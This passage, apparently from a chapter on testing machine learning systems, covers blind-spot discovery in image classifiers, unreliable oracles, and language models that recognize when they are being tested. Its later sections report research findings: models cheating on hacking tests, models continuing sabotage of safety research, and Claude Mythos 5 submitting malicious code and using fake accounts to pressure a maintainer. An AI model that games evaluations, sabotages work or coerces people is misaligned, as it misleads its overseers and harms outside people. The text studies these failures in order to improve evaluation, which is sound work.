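| Group | Images | Zebras | Share of zebras | Belongs to the blind spot |
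|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 90% | yes |
| 2 | 30 | 24 | 80% | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 20% | no |

Groups 1 and 2 contain 42 of the 50 zebras, or 84 percent, so the method has discovered the blind spot. If the network has a second blind spot that no group matches, the discovery rate is 1/2. The false discovery rate is 1/3, because group 3 belongs to neither blind spot.

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large public collection, using blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds to 50 percent because the task was harder. These are the average discovery rates:

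| Method | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs. The methods generally did worse when a network had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse when a blind spot was more specific, although Spotlight was an exception on the drawings. For the photographs, the researchers counted only the 65 of 90 networks that had learned all the intended blind spots.

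In practice the results could be even worse. Plumb and colleagues chose each method's settings using 20 networks with known blind spots, which a team testing a real product would not have. Blind spots created by wrong labels may also differ from those that arise naturally. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later reused the drawings, with four varying features, to compare PlaneSpot with a new method called InfEmbed. It also relied on planted blind spots, so whether the results hold for natural ones remains unknown.

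The planted blind spots also show how much a coverage score can miss. Suppose drawings have eight features with two values each. Six well-chosen drawings can cover every pair of values. But a blind spot that depends on five features occupies one of 2^5 = 32 combinations, and six drawings can include at most six of those combinations. If the blind spot is equally likely to be any of the 32, the drawings have at most a 19 percent chance of including it. For a blind spot that depends on seven features, the chance is at most 5 percent.

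Discovery methods can't fill this gap alone, because they only find errors among the images they receive. If a suite has no images of zebras, no discovery method will find a blind spot for zebras. Coverage can prompt a team to collect the missing images, and a discovery method can then search for high-error groups that the concept list does not name.

### When the oracle is wrong

Running more tests can make up for some of the oracle's mistakes. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, 30 passes rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, rather than 10 percent, and the team needs about twice as many tests to make up the difference. But if the oracle accepts every failure of a particular kind, no number of tests will reveal it. For example, if the people who label road images all accept a braking distance that is too long on wet roads, the system could pass thousands of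 tests in rainy scenes despite this failure.

This can easily happen when the oracle checks only the final result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, analysed how language models behaved in its tests of hacking skills and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. An oracle that checks only the submitted answer would count a successful cheat as a pass. To catch the cheating, the oracle would have to examine how the model reached the answer.

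Random testing makes a reliable oracle even more important because it requires so many tests. Hamlet and Taylor consider random testing impractical at that scale unless a machine can judge the results. An automatic grader makes large suites practical, but any systematic error in the grader affects every suite it grades.

### When a model recognizes a test

A test result is evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Unlike an image classifier, a language model may pick up clues from the wording or setting that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. It also found that two of the models could distinguish such scenarios from real use when prompted.

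Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 percent of real requests of some kind, but recognizes 90 percent of tests as tests and never misbehaves on those. It will then fail only 1 percent of the tests. After 300 passes and no failures, a tester would normally rule out failure rates above 1 percent, even though the rate in real use is 10 percent. If the model recognizes every test, even a million passes can't rule out any failure rate in real use. Unlike a random grading error, this error is hard to correct for, because the tester rarely knows how many tests the model recognizes.

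In another set of sabotage tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage attempts in 7 percent of cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because of "increasing evaluation awareness in models combined with limited coverage of misaligned behaviours". Adding scenarios would address the limited coverage, but the models might recognize those as tests too.

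Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

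A model could therefore pass a question-and-answer test that covers the concept "harm to an outside person" and still carry out the attack in a longer task, so a tester would need to cover the concept in both settings. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Running the same scenarios more often would not settle the question, since the models should keep passing under either explanation. Researchers could instead vary the clues that reveal a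 test while keeping the task the same, or compare the results with records of how the models behave in real use.
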